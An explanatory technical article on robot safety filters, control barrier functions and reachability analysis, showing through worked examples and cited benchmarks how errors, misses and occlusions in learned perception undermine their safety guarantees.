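# Safety guarantees that depend on learned perception

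## Safety filters and the perception they rely on

A safety filter is a small program that sits between the software or person steering a machine and the machine's motors. It checks each command against a safety condition and, if the command would violate the condition, changes it as little as possible. It treats commands the same way whether they come from a joystick, a hand-written controller or a large neural network. This is much of its appeal, because engineers only have to prove something about the filter, which is short, and the proof then covers any planner that sends it commands.

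Such a proof applies to a mathematical model, which consists of equations for how the machine moves and a description of where the danger is. In a laboratory, a motion-capture system or a hand-measured map can supply that description. On a road or in a kitchen, it often comes from learned perception: neural networks that turn images or laser scans into object outlines, distances or an estimate of the machine's own position. The guarantee then depends on what those networks output. Starting with a case that has no perception makes it easier to see where.

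### A robot and a wall

In this example, a robot drives straight at a wall and must stay at least 0.5 metres away. Its distance from the wall is d metres, and the command u sets its speed towards the wall in metres per second. The robot moves at exactly the commanded speed, so d shrinks at the rate u. The safety margin is h = d − 0.5, which is positive when the robot is more than 0.5 metres from the wall, zero at the limit and negative when it is too close.

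A crude filter could wait until h reaches zero and then forbid all forward motion. The method of control barrier functions (CBFs) acts earlier, by limiting how fast h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −α·h

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive constant that the engineer picks. Since ḣ = −u in this example, the condition becomes u ≤ α(d − 0.5), or u ≤ d − 0.5 when α = 1 per second. The robot may move at up to 2.5 metres per second when it is three metres from the wall and up to 0.5 metres per second at one metre, and it must stand still at half a metre. If the planner keeps commanding 1 metre per second, the filter allows it until d = 1.5, then lowers the speed as the distance shrinks.

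The condition ḣ + αh ≥ 0 keeps h from turning negative if the robot starts on the right side of the limit. The derivative of he^(αt) is e^(αt)(ḣ + αh), which is never negative under this condition, so he^(αt) never drops below its starting value h(0). It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), and this lower bound is never negative when h(0) isn't. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety of Perception-Based Control, Part I* (Hu, 2023) uses the bound to introduce the method to students. A robot that starts at three metres and always drives as fast as the filter permits approaches the limit without crossing it, with 0.92 metres of margin left after one second, 0.12 after three and under 0.02 after five.

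The constant α sets how late the filter intervenes, and a smaller value makes the robot slow down sooner. The choice matters more for real robots than in the example because they do not reach a new speed instantly. In *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems*, Molnar, Cosner and colleagues (2021) simulated a robot that follows its speed command with a lag and sent it past two obstacles. With α at 0.1 or 0.2 per second it stayed clear of both, but at 0.5 or 1 it broke the safety condition. Their theorem explains the difference by showing that the robot stays safe if it corrects errors in its speed at a faster rate than α and does not start with too large an error for its distance. So α = 1, which is safe for the idealised robot above, can be too large for a heavier one even when every distance is exact.

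### The general form

For a real machine the single number d gives way to a state x, a list that might hold position, heading and speed. The standard theory covers dynamics that are linear in the command, apart from a term that does not depend on it:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

The term f(x) describes how the state drifts without any input, and g(x) how each command acts on it. In the wall example x is d, f is zero and g is −1. The safe set contains the states where h(x) ≥ 0. The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in this set, at least one available command satisfies

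ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α may now be any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The filter takes the command u₀ that the planner wants and solves a small optimisation problem: find the u closest to u₀, in squared distance, that satisfies the condition. Because u enters the condition linearly, this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that a computer can solve many times a second.

Sometimes the solution can be written as a formula. For a round obstacle of radius r, Molnar and colleagues define h as the distance to the obstacle's centre minus r, and the command is a velocity. The solution leaves the sideways part of the velocity unchanged and reduces the part that points at the obstacle by only as much as the condition requires.

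The filter provides forward invariance, meaning that a system that starts in a set stays in it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to the mathematician Mitio Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that a set of this kind is invariant exactly when h does not decrease anywhere on its boundary. The CBF condition matches Nagumo's on the boundary, where h and α(h) are both zero. It also applies inside the set, so the machine slows down before it reaches the boundary. The theorem requires that the slope of h not vanish on the boundary and that the filtered command not change too abruptly with the state. If noise or a modelling error pushes the system slightly out of the safe set, a controller that obeys the condition drives it back. In the wall example, the speed limit turns negative below half a metre, so the robot has to reverse.

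Finding h is the hard part, because the definition requires an available command at every state in the set, and a plain distance often fails this requirement once brakes and steering have limits. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, note that there is no universal method for constructing h. They tried two common constructions on a simulated car that had to stay on a race track within set speeds, and the filtered car stayed safe in only 68% of trials with one and 86% with the other. The failures came from the constructions rather than from perception. One construction covered the track's edge but not the limits on speed and turning, and the other merged several barrier functions into one that was not guaranteed to be valid.

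### Reachability filters

The other main family, reachability analysis, computes the safe set instead of guessing a function for it. It finds every state a system could reach, or every state from which the system can still avoid danger, under worst-case disturbances. Most filters use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, named after the equation that its central quantity satisfies.

That quantity is the value function V. Let l(x) be the safety margin at state x, such as the distance to the nearest forbidden state, with a minus sign if the system is already in one. Then V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the system starts at x and steers as well as possible. The system can stay safe forever from x exactly when V(x) is at least zero.

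V differs from a plain distance when the robot at the wall has brakes of limited strength. A robot with speed v and maximum deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so V = d − 0.5 − v²/(2a). For example, a robot 1.4 metres from the wall, travelling towards it at 2 metres per second with a maximum deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, has 0.9 metres left before it breaks the rule. It needs 1 metre to stop, so V is −0.1 and no command can keep it from breaking the rule.

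For most machines nobody can write V down as a formula, so a computer works it out by repeating one step over a grid of states:

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(next state) }

The value V of a state is thus the smaller of its current margin and the best value reachable one step later. To allow for wind, slippery ground or an inexact model, *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) takes a second minimum, inside the maximum, over all disturbances within given bounds. The filter passes a command if the next state keeps V ≥ 0 under the worst disturbance. Otherwise it uses the safe control, which makes the next V as large as possible.

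The set where V ≥ 0 is the largest possible safe set, whereas a valid CBF often certifies a smaller one. A filter that uses a smaller set is conservative, meaning that it loses performance by forbidding actions that would have been safe. The reachability method, however, requires a lot of computation. For a race car with only five state variables, Wang and colleagues needed a grid of about 159 million points, and they put the practical limit at roughly six dimensions on standard hardware. A switching reachability filter leaves the planner's commands unchanged until the last moment and then replaces them completely, which can make the machine jerk back and forth at the edge of the safe set, while a CBF filter adjusts the commands gradually.

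Neural networks can approximate V or h for larger systems, but the guarantee does not automatically carry over to the approximation, which must be verified afterwards.

### From the sensor to the constraint

The discussion so far has taken x and h as given. Cosner (2025), in *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty*, lists perfect knowledge of the state and dynamics among the assumptions behind CBF guarantees, and warns that these assumptions rarely hold in practice and can create false confidence. Rober and colleagues observe that most work on safety filters assumes perfect state information. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) states that a filter needs up-to-date state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds, as well as correct optimisation.

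A complete system best shows how much processing lies between a camera and the number h. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a robot arm that works at a table among everyday objects. A model that handles both images and text receives a picture of the table and the arm's instruction, and identifies the one object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. A second network finds that object in the picture and draws a box around it. Depth readings turn the pixels in the box into points in space, and a second depth camera behind the scene adds the far side. The software drops points outside the workspace, discards the 20% farthest from the centre, keeps only the largest remaining cluster and fits the smallest enclosing ellipsoid around it. Another ellipsoid stands for the gripper, and h is a signed distance between the two. The quadratic program from the textbook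 runs only after all these steps.

The theorem in the paper is correct, and the paper states its assumptions openly. The theorem guarantees that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system has assessed the danger accurately, filtered the points precisely and represented the whole obstacle. The fitted ellipsoid encloses the points that remain after filtering, but whether it also encloses the carton depends on the networks and the depth cameras, which the proof does not cover.

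Other designs compute h differently. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) describes a drone that builds a grid map of occupied and free cells as it flies, and derives h from the distance to the nearest occupied cell. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) surveys filters that use either the raw points from a depth camera or a learned 3D model of the scene that can render new views. Filters that use such a model assume that nothing in the scene moves, because the software cannot rebuild the model fast enough to keep up with moving obstacles.

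Researchers can also skip the geometry and train a network that maps sensor readings directly to a safety value. Wang and colleagues did this for a simulated race car, with 20 laser distances among the inputs, and the filtered car stayed safe in every trial. A single network then serves as both perception and certificate, so there is no separate distance or outline to check.

### Two jobs for perception

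Learned perception does two different things for a safety filter. It can estimate the system's own state, or it can draw the obstacles.

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the ground, is a standard example of state estimation. A network uses pictures from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and that line. A controller steers using these estimates, and the aircraft's movement changes what the camera records next, so perception and control form a closed loop. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used two safety limits from their industrial partner, which require the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centreline and its heading to stay within 35 degrees of it. On a set of 11,108 images, the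 network's average error was about 1.2 metres in position and 7.9 degrees in heading.

In a task like this, the danger zone is known beforehand. The edges of a runway do not move, so Rober and colleagues could compute V for a simulated taxiing aircraft before it set off, with the limit at 10 metres either side of the centreline. While the aircraft taxis, the network supplies only the state estimate at which the filter looks up V. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) writes the estimate as x̂ = x + e, the true state plus an error. The error is a short list of numbers in metres and degrees, so an engineer can measure and bound it, then design the filter to be safe for every state within that bound.

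The arm at the table has the opposite problem. Its joint sensors measure its own pose accurately, but it relies on the network to locate the cup or the carton. The network's output therefore determines h itself, and with it the shape of the safe set. An error can still be a matter of centimetres, if the outline is too small or the depth is off. But the network may also miss the cup entirely, and then there is no estimate to compare with the truth and no e to bound. The optimisation problem has one constraint fewer, and the filter passes a command that moves the arm through the cup. Widening the margin around detected objects doesn't help with undetected ones, so the remedies for this job have to include some statement about what the detector finds, or about the space where it has found nothing.

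In the wall example, the distance d depends on state estimation if the wall is on a map and the robot works out its own position from camera images. If the robot has no map and a network has to find the wall, d depends on obstacle detection and has no value unless the network detects the wall. A car in traffic needs both at the same time, because it must know its position relative to the lane markings and the outline of anything standing in the lane.

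## What a missed object, a wrong distance or a hidden object does to the proof

The theorem behind a safety filter guarantees that the machine stays in the safe set if certain premises hold. A perception error makes a premise false, though the theorem itself remains true. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) lists three premises for a CBF filter. Some command within the motors' limits must always satisfy the condition on h, the optimisation problem must remain solvable as the machine moves, and the set where h ≥ 0 must contain no actual collision states. Wrong distances and missing objects make the last premise false. If the network places a wall too far away, the set where h ≥ 0 includes states in which the robot hits the wall, and the filter can let the robot enter them while keeping it inside the set.

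### The wall example with errors

Suppose the robot again starts three metres from the wall, with α = 1 per second and a planner that always drives as fast as the filter permits, but the network reports d + 0.3 instead of d. The filter computes its margin from the report, so it enforces u ≤ (d + 0.3) − 0.5 = d − 0.2. The robot crosses the half-metre limit after about 2.2 seconds and settles 0.2 metres from the wall. The filter's computed value of h stays positive throughout, so an engineer who read only the filter's log would find nothing wrong.

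If the robot always overestimates its distance to the wall by b metres, it comes to rest 0.5 − b metres from the wall. If b is greater than 0.5, it hits the wall at b − 0.5 metres per second.

| Network's report | Speed limit the filter enforces | Where the robot ends up | h as the filter computes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance | u ≤ d − 0.5 | 0.5 m from the wall | positive |
| 0.3 m too far | u ≤ d − 0.2 | 0.2 m from the wall | positive |
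| 0.6 m too far | u ≤ d + 0.1 | hits the wall at 0.1 m/s | positive |
| 0.3 m too near | u ≤ d − 0.8 | 0.8 m from the wall | positive |
| No wall | none | hits the wall at the planner's speed | no value |

An error that grows with distance does less harm to this idealised robot, because it shrinks as the robot approaches the wall. If every reported distance is 20% too long, the robot settles at 0.42 metres. The error does more harm when the brakes are limited. The braking robot from the reachability example needs a metre to stop from 2 metres per second, so it has to start braking at 1.5 metres. With the same 20% error, it starts at 1.25 metres and stops a quarter of a metre from the wall.

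When the network fails to detect the wall, the filter has no constraint to enforce. If the planner commands 1 metre per second, the filter passes the command unchanged and the robot hits the wall after three seconds. The filter raises no alarm, because its output is the same as in an empty room. When there are several objects, using the filter can be worse than having no filter, because the constraints from the detected objects may push the robot towards the one the network missed.

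A hidden object leaves the same gap in the constraints even if the network makes no mistakes. A person behind a parked van does not affect h until the camera can see them, and by then there may be too little distance left to stop. If the robot with the one-metre stopping distance first detects an object 0.8 metres ahead, it will hit the object at about 0.9 metres per second even if the filter makes it brake as hard as it can.

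### When a new observation replaces the old one

So far h has depended on the state alone. A robot that builds h from its sensors has a function of the state x and of the observation o, meaning whatever the perception software currently outputs, such as a grid of occupied cells or a list of objects. Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2025), in *ORN-CBF*, write the condition for this case as

∇ₓh·ẋ + ∇ₒh·ȯ ≥ −α(h)

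The term ∇ₓh·ẋ is the part of the change in h that comes from the robot's own motion, which the filter controls. The term ∇ₒh·ȯ is the part that comes from changes in the observation. Computing it would require knowing how the perception software's output will change.

Leaving this term out can break the rule even when every distance is exact. If the wall is replaced by a cart rolling towards the robot at 0.3 metres per second, the distance shrinks at u + 0.3, so the correct limit is u ≤ d − 0.8. A filter that ignores the cart's motion still enforces u ≤ d − 0.5. The robot ends up backing away at 0.3 metres per second with the cart 0.2 metres in front of it, the same gap that a 0.3-metre error in the distance produced at the wall. Engineers can estimate the missing term for an object that the software already tracks, and *Radar-Native Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proposes taking it directly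 from a radar's Doppler measurement of relative speed.

Nobody can compute the term for an object that is not yet in the observation. A sensor model predicts how known obstacles will shift within the field of view as the robot moves, but Derajić and colleagues point out that it cannot predict obstacles the robot has yet to observe. They therefore hold the observation fixed between updates and require only

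∇ₓh·ẋ ≥ −α(h)

for the current map. This is legitimate while nothing in the surroundings moves, because the old map still describes the same objects correctly. The difficulty moves to the instant when a new observation arrives and the software replaces the whole function h. They call this "the most critical moment".

The wall proof shows what goes wrong there. It relied on the product he^(αt) never decreasing. Between updates that remains true, but at the update at time tⱼ the value of h changes all at once by some amount Δⱼ. Adding up the jumps gives

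h(t) ≥ e^(−αt) · (h(0) + Σⱼ e^(αtⱼ)Δⱼ)

Without jumps, the sum is zero and the bound is the same as before. A large enough negative jump makes the right-hand side negative, and then the bound no longer rules out a violation. For example, if the nearest reported surface is three metres ahead, h = 2.5. If the network then detects a glass panel 0.3 metres ahead in the next image, h drops to −0.2 in one step, even though every earlier command satisfied the condition.

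The idealised robot can respond by reversing. A heavier machine may have no command that satisfies the condition after such a drop, in which case the optimisation problem has no solution. Derajić describes the usual workaround of letting the software violate the constraint at a penalty, so that it always returns some command. The invariance guarantee applies only while the violation is zero.

Control theorists have long studied hybrid systems, which combine smooth motion with sudden changes. Maghenem and Sanfelice (2019), in *Sufficient conditions for forward invariance and contractivity in hybrid inclusions*, observe that such a system can leave a set either by moving smoothly out of it or by jumping out. Their theorem therefore has one condition on the rate of change and another that requires every jump starting in the set to land in it. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric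 Hybrid Systems* (2026) also separates the two conditions. One of the 2019 examples is a bouncing ball whose energy must stay below a limit. Its energy is constant in flight, and the ball never leaves a bounce faster than it arrived, so the laws of physics ensure that the jump condition holds, whereas no comparable law limits what will appear in a camera's next image.

Designers have to assume something instead. Derajić and colleagues assume that new obstacles usually enter at the edge of the field of view, and the later dissertation turns this into an inequality:

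ρ − v·Δt > β

Here ρ is the distance from the robot to the edge of the mapped area, v is its top speed, Δt is the time between observations, and β is the distance from an obstacle at which a collision becomes unavoidable. For the simulated quadcopter in *ORN-CBF*, the map reaches 3 metres in each direction and refreshes five times a second. At 2 metres per second along one axis, the quadcopter travels 0.4 metres between maps, so a new obstacle is at least 2.6 metres away when it first appears. The quadcopter can decelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop, which leaves a margin of at least 0.6 metres.

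The inequality no longer guarantees safety if something appears in the middle of the map. Derajić and colleagues exclude objects that emerge from behind others from the scope of their paper. A chair that the network fails to detect until the robot is a metre away has the same effect, however large the map is. Derajić also notes that even when obstacles enter at the edge, a robot may be able to avoid either the new obstacle or the old ones, but not all of them together.

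*ORN-CBF* also guarantees that the predicted safe set never overlaps an observed obstacle, however badly the network approximates the value function. The method starts with the distance to the observed obstacles, and the network can only subtract from it. The guarantee doesn't cover an obstacle that is missing from the map, because that distance doesn't account for it.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) rules out the bad jump by assumption. Its first assumption is that an update of h never immediately makes the robot's current position unsafe. The paper describes CORE, a system in which a vision-language model uses camera images to infer safety rules, such as keeping clear of a wet-floor sign. A segmentation network then locates the sign, and a CBF filter enforces the rule. CORE failed in three of 60 simulated trials.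 In two, the model recognised the hazard too late to prevent the unsafe behaviour, and in the third, the system located a rule wrongly in space. The team traced no failure to the filter, which enforced whatever h it received.

*Safe Navigation in Unmapped Environments for Robotic Systems with Input Constraints* (2024) removes the jump from the mathematics by blending successive maps into one function that changes smoothly with time, so that a derivative exists throughout. This makes the proof cleaner, but a robot that first detects a glass panel at 0.3 metres still has only that distance in which to avoid it.

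### Why a margin covers noise but not misses

Suppose the engineers know that the reported distance, d̂, is never wrong by more than ε. They can subtract ε from every report and enforce

u ≤ α(d̂ − ε − 0.5)

Because d̂ − ε is never larger than the true distance, every command that passes this test also satisfies the original condition, so the proof is valid again. However, the robot may stop farther from the wall than the original condition requires. With ε = 0.3, it stops between 0.5 and 1.1 metres away, depending on the error. Dean and colleagues extend the idea to errors in a full state estimate.

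Noise that fluctuates quickly has an even milder effect. If the reported distance alternates many times a second between 0.3 metres too long and 0.3 metres too short, the errors in the speed limit largely cancel, and the robot stays close to the half-metre mark even without a margin.

If perception misses an object, such as the cup in the robot arm's path, the filter has no d̂ to correct. A margin wide enough to cover every possible missed object would cover the whole room. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) therefore treat failures to detect an obstacle as a separate kind of fault, and argue that methods for uncertain positions and velocities do not directly address it. Ravichandran and colleagues also distinguish failed detections from the state errors that measurement-robust filters handle.

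They add that misses tend to persist, since a hazard that is hard to detect in one image is probably hard to detect in the next. Taking more images may therefore not make up for a miss. If a detector misses an object in 10% of images and the misses are independent, it misses the object in three consecutive images 0.1% of the time. If the cause is an unusual shape or a reflective surface that stays in view, the figure can remain near 10%.

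In practice, it can be hard to separate a wrong distance from a missed object. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) notes that a large position error can count as both a missed object and a false one, depending on how the evaluation matches reports to real objects. For example, a wall at one metre that the network places at four metres could be treated as a bounded error with ε = 3, but a filter with that margin would stop the robot 3.5 metres from a wall even when the report is exact. Errors in an object's outline are ambiguous in the same way. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which describes a filter for robot arms, reports that noisy depth points can produce an ellipsoid smaller than the object it stands for. The part that sticks out can be described as an error of a few centimetres or as a missed piece of the object.

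### Errors that cost safety and errors that cost performance

In the table above, overestimates and misses let the robot into the danger zone, while an underestimate of 0.3 metres only makes it stop early. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) makes the same distinction for automated vehicles. It groups misses with the distance and speed errors that make a dangerous scene look safe, because both can leave a vehicle driving on when it should brake. It groups false alarms with the errors that make a safe scene look dangerous, which lead to needless braking.

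*The missing link* (2021), on how to argue that a perception component is safe enough, notes that a miss or a false alarm may be hazardous close to the vehicle but harmless far away. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores each error by the braking or steering it would demand. In one recorded street scene, a detector missed a car ahead in the same lane for 38 frames. Avoiding it by braking alone would have taken 10 metres per second squared, the highest value the score allows, but a gentle lane change at about 0.5 would have been enough. Two other misses in the scene were on the opposite side of the road. One false object called for braking of only 1.46 metres per second squared in each frame, but it persisted for 24 frames, and the lost speed added up to 17.5 metres per second.

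An error that makes the filter too cautious can also be dangerous. Suppose the robot stands 0.6 metres from the wall and the network reports 0.3. The filter then enforces u ≤ −0.2 and drives the robot backwards at 0.2 metres per second, towards whatever is behind it. If the network has missed a person there, the underestimated distance to the wall causes a collision. An overly cautious error is therefore safe only if stopping or retreating is safe.

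For the same reason, the filter's own value of h is weak evidence of either safety or a violation. The overestimates in the wall example kept it positive during a real violation. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026) reports the opposite error in a simulation where a robot had to keep objects in view. False detections made the estimated barrier value spike and sometimes turn negative, while the value computed from the objects' true positions never did.

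### How often researchers state the assumption

All these cases fit a formula in Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of proofs about cyber-physical systems, which are machines that software controls through sensors and motors:

(guarantee about the model) and (true assumptions) ⇒ (guarantee about the real machine)

The proof's assumptions connect the model, including the data and networks that engineers used during design, to the real world, including the surroundings in which the machine operates. The proof shows that the machine is safe if the assumptions hold, but a false assumption does not imply a crash. A robot with a 0.3-metre error may never come near a wall. However, its safety then depends on luck or on the planner, and the proof no longer gives a reason to expect it.

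Li and colleagues studied which assumptions researchers write down. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand from 104 papers, published from 2014 to 2024, on control, formal verification and the monitoring of running systems. They gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags and sorted the tags into four groups. Of the 637 tags assigned, 53.8% were for modelling assumptions, for instance that a set of equations describes the machine well enough. Another 19.0% were for constraints from outside the system, 18.7% for physical conditions and 8.5% for sensing and perception.

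Safety was the most common type of guarantee, at 27% of the guarantee tags. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind guarantees of feasibility (that a valid plan exists) or performance. The team had expected a larger share because missed obstacles and outdated detections often contribute to unsafe behaviour, but this was their judgement and they did not calculate a figure for comparison. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare, and most papers treated a network as just another part of the model.

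These figures cover only the assumptions stated in one sample of papers. The percentages count tags rather than papers, and a proof about a machine with no camera has no perception assumption to state, so they do not show that 91.5% of proofs ignore perception. The tagging involved judgement, and the team double-checked only 10 to 20% of it. The team may have put some assumptions about sensing or perception under the broad tag "system abstraction", which covers 35.5% of the total. Li and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that their search terms probably favoured papers on modelling and verification. Some omissions may also be due to page limits rather than gaps in the systems themselves. A count of written assumptions also cannot measure how often they fail in use. The survey does support the narrower conclusion that readers of this literature will often have to work out for themselves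 what a safety proof requires of the sensors.

Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay proved safety for a system that sometimes loses measurements, provided the losses follow a stated pattern, such as no more than k missing in any m consecutive measurements. An engineer can check such a condition against recorded data. Li and colleagues likewise ask researchers whose proofs rely on perception to state the noise, delay and dropouts the proof tolerates and the lowest detection rate it needs for the objects that matter, and then to show how the guarantee changes as those figures get worse.

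## Measured errors in segmentation, depth and detection

The detection rate or distance error that a proof tolerates is informative only when compared with what perception networks achieve. Researchers measure this on benchmarks, which are recorded images with objects marked by people or distances measured by instruments. The network runs on these images without a robot, planner or filter. Scores on many benchmarks have risen quickly, and the remaining errors concentrate on small, thin, transparent and partly hidden objects.

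### Objects the network does not mark

Recall, the share of real objects that a network finds, is the simplest score for missed objects. In *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026) measured it for SAM3, a segmentation network that takes a short phrase such as "traffic cone" and marks every matching object in an image. They used images from nuScenes, a set of street scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore with six cameras and a laser scanner. SAM3 marked 84.2% of the 134,565 objects under the right name and 87.5% under any name.

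A safety filter can often ignore class labels, because a cone labelled as a barrier still produces a constraint. SAM3 masked 85.8% of cones but labelled only 72.1% correctly, so wrong labels explain much of its error on cones. For pedestrians the figures were 79.5% and 77.1%, so most of the error came from the roughly one pedestrian in five who had no mask. These figures include everyone within 40 metres, however hidden, so recall for a person nearby in plain view should be higher. The test was lenient about outlines, though, because a mask passed if its overlap with the object was at least a quarter of the total area the two covered. A mask over only a quarter of a person could therefore count as a detection.

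Some systems, like the robot arm at the table, use a vision-language model to pick out the obstacle. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) tested such models on targets of different sizes. The models divide an image into patches, called tokens, and the paper measured target size as the number of tokens along a side. Gemini 2.5 found half the targets at 1.28 tokens, Qwen3-VL at 0.54 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.35. GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached one half near or below the smallest size tested. Recall rose gradually with target size for every model, so a designer cannot name a sharp size limit above which detection is certain.

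The definition of a small target varies between tests. In *Connecting the Dots* (2025), four open-vocabulary detectors, which look for objects matching a text description, found between 90.2% and 96.9% of small targets. Targets counted as small if they covered less than 5% of the image, so a square about 220 pixels wide would qualify in a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel image.

Errors on thin objects are harder to measure. *SAM-MI* (2025) reports that its segmentation method fails on chair legs, partly because the points where it samples the image can miss them. *OVS-DINO* (2026) describes lamps and flowers that its network misses or merges into their surroundings. For drones, the worst case is a wire, which covers few pixels and often contrasts little with its background. According to *UCorr* (2025), no real aerial recordings include both the outlines of wires and precise distances to them, so its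 tests use simulated flights from the DDOS dataset.

### Objects nobody trained the network to find

Road-anomaly benchmarks test networks on things absent from their training data, such as an animal or lost cargo on the road. The network scores each pixel by how unusual it looks. Average precision (AP) measures how well these scores rank anomalous pixels above ordinary ones, and a perfect ranking gets 100%. The other common measure, FPR95, is the share of ordinary pixels that the network wrongly flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

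Progress on both has been rapid. On the Lost & Found part of the Fishyscapes benchmark, a 2017 method had an AP of 40% and an FPR95 of 10.4%, and *OoDDINO* (2025) reached 93% and 0.06%. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, *LARAD* (2026) reports an AP of 96.6% and an FPR95 of 2.5% for anomalies anywhere in the scene, and an FPR95 of 0.07% for small obstacles on the road.

A network can score well on these measures and still miss an object entirely. If the images contain a cow of 10,000 pixels and a brick of 400, a network that marks the whole cow and none of the brick has caught 96% of the anomalous pixels. Newer labels for individual objects, which *SAFe* (2026) uses alongside the pixel scores, reveal such a miss. The standard scores also count only pixels on the road and pavement, as *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025), a dataset of laser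 scans, scores only objects that returned more than five laser points, although most of its anomalies returned very few.

Lowering the detection threshold reduces misses, but unexpected objects are so rare that false alarms soon outnumber them. In the STU scans that *ReinSeg* (2026) uses for evaluation, 87,499 of 193.9 million points belong to anomalies, or about one in 2,200. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the network would flag about 22 ordinary points for every anomalous one, and the vehicle could hardly move if a filter treated them all as obstacles. Errors also depend on driving conditions. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) finds that models that score well on older benchmarks often do worse in low light and dense fog. In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025), networks trained on German streets produced many false alarms on Indian ones, and more at night.

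### Distance from two cameras

A stereo camera consists of two cameras side by side, B metres apart. A point in the scene appears at slightly different places in the two images, and the shift between them, in pixels, is the disparity D. If f is the focal length in pixels, similar triangles give the distance z:

z = f·B/D

The network's task is to find which pixel in one image matches which pixel in the other. To see what a small matching error does, take the derivative of z with respect to D. Its size is f·B/D², and substituting D = f·B/z turns this into z²/(f·B). A matching error of δ pixels therefore gives

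depth error ≈ z²·δ/(f·B)

For a small camera with f = 700 pixels and B = 0.12 metres, an error of half a pixel causes a depth error of about 0.15 metres at 5 metres and 0.6 metres at 10, because depth error grows with the square of the distance.

The half-pixel error barely affects the slow robot at the wall, because at half a metre it shifts the depth estimate by only 1.5 millimetres. A faster machine has to start braking from farther away. At 6 metres per second, decelerating at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 9 metres to stop, so it must brake at 9.5 metres to keep a half-metre margin. At that distance, the same half-pixel error is about 0.54 metres. If the error makes the wall look farther away, the machine brakes late enough to use up practically the whole margin.

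Common stereo scores can hide errors much larger than this. The D1 score, for example, counts a pixel as wrong only if its disparity is off by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5%, as *Fast-FoundationStereo* (2025) explains. With the small camera above, a wall at 10 metres has a disparity of 8.4 pixels. If the network outputs 5.4, the wall appears 15.6 metres away and the pixel still counts as correct. The usual D1 benchmark, KITTI, contains driving scenes recorded with cameras much farther apart, so the same disparity error produces a smaller depth error there. Researchers also often exclude pixels that only one camera can see, as *WAVE-Stereo* (2026) does on three of its benchmarks.

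The formula assumes that the network has found roughly the right match. On a window, the network may instead match the room behind the glass, and on a mirror, the reflection. δ can then be many pixels. Zama Ramirez, Tosi and colleagues (2025), in *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on HR Depth from Images*, compared competition entries on such surfaces. The entry that did best on transparent and mirror pixels was off by more than 2 pixels on 42% of them, compared with 23% of other pixels. Two pixels is a strict limit for images more than 4,000 pixels wide. The entry with the best score over whole images was off by more than 8 pixels on 24% of transparent and mirror pixels, compared with 1% of the rest.

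Methods have since improved, and *PromptStereo* (2026) had less than half the error of the next-best method on the same collection of scenes. Thin objects remain a weakness even for strong networks. *Left-Right-Consistent Iterative Stereo Matching via Cross-Injection* (2026) shows that FoundationStereo, a leading network, sometimes smears street lamps into the sky behind them, and that the paper's own addition makes this worse.

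The problem remains if the cameras are replaced with an active sensor, which sends out light and measures what returns. *When Depth Lies* (2026) describes how such sensors may return no reading from a transparent object, or may return the distance to whatever is behind it. According to *PEM* (2023), laser scanners and radar also perform worse on dark or non-reflective surfaces.

### Distance from one camera

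Networks that estimate distance from a single image have an extra difficulty, because the image alone may not determine the scale. A photograph of a blank wall looks much the same from 1 metre as from 5. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, tested 11 current models on 4,406 everyday images from seven datasets. They counted an image as a failure if fewer than half its pixels were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. The best performer, MoGe-3 with the camera's focal length supplied, failed on 7.7% of images. Across all models and settings, 79% of the failures were cases where the model got the shape right and only the scale wrong.

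The direction of the error matters for a safety filter, and it varied with the model and the dataset. Without the focal length, MoGe-3 underestimated distances on all seven datasets, which mostly reduces performance. Metric3D-v2 estimated nearly every scene in the DIODE dataset at about 1.47 times its true distance. With that error, the idealised robot would settle 0.34 metres from the wall instead of 0.5. The braking robot, which has to start braking at 1.5 metres, would start at 1.02 and stop two centimetres from the wall.

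An engineer can divide out a known constant factor, but not errors that vary from image to image. On DIODE, MoGe-2 had almost no average bias, yet it failed on 19% of the images because it overestimated depth in some and underestimated it in others.

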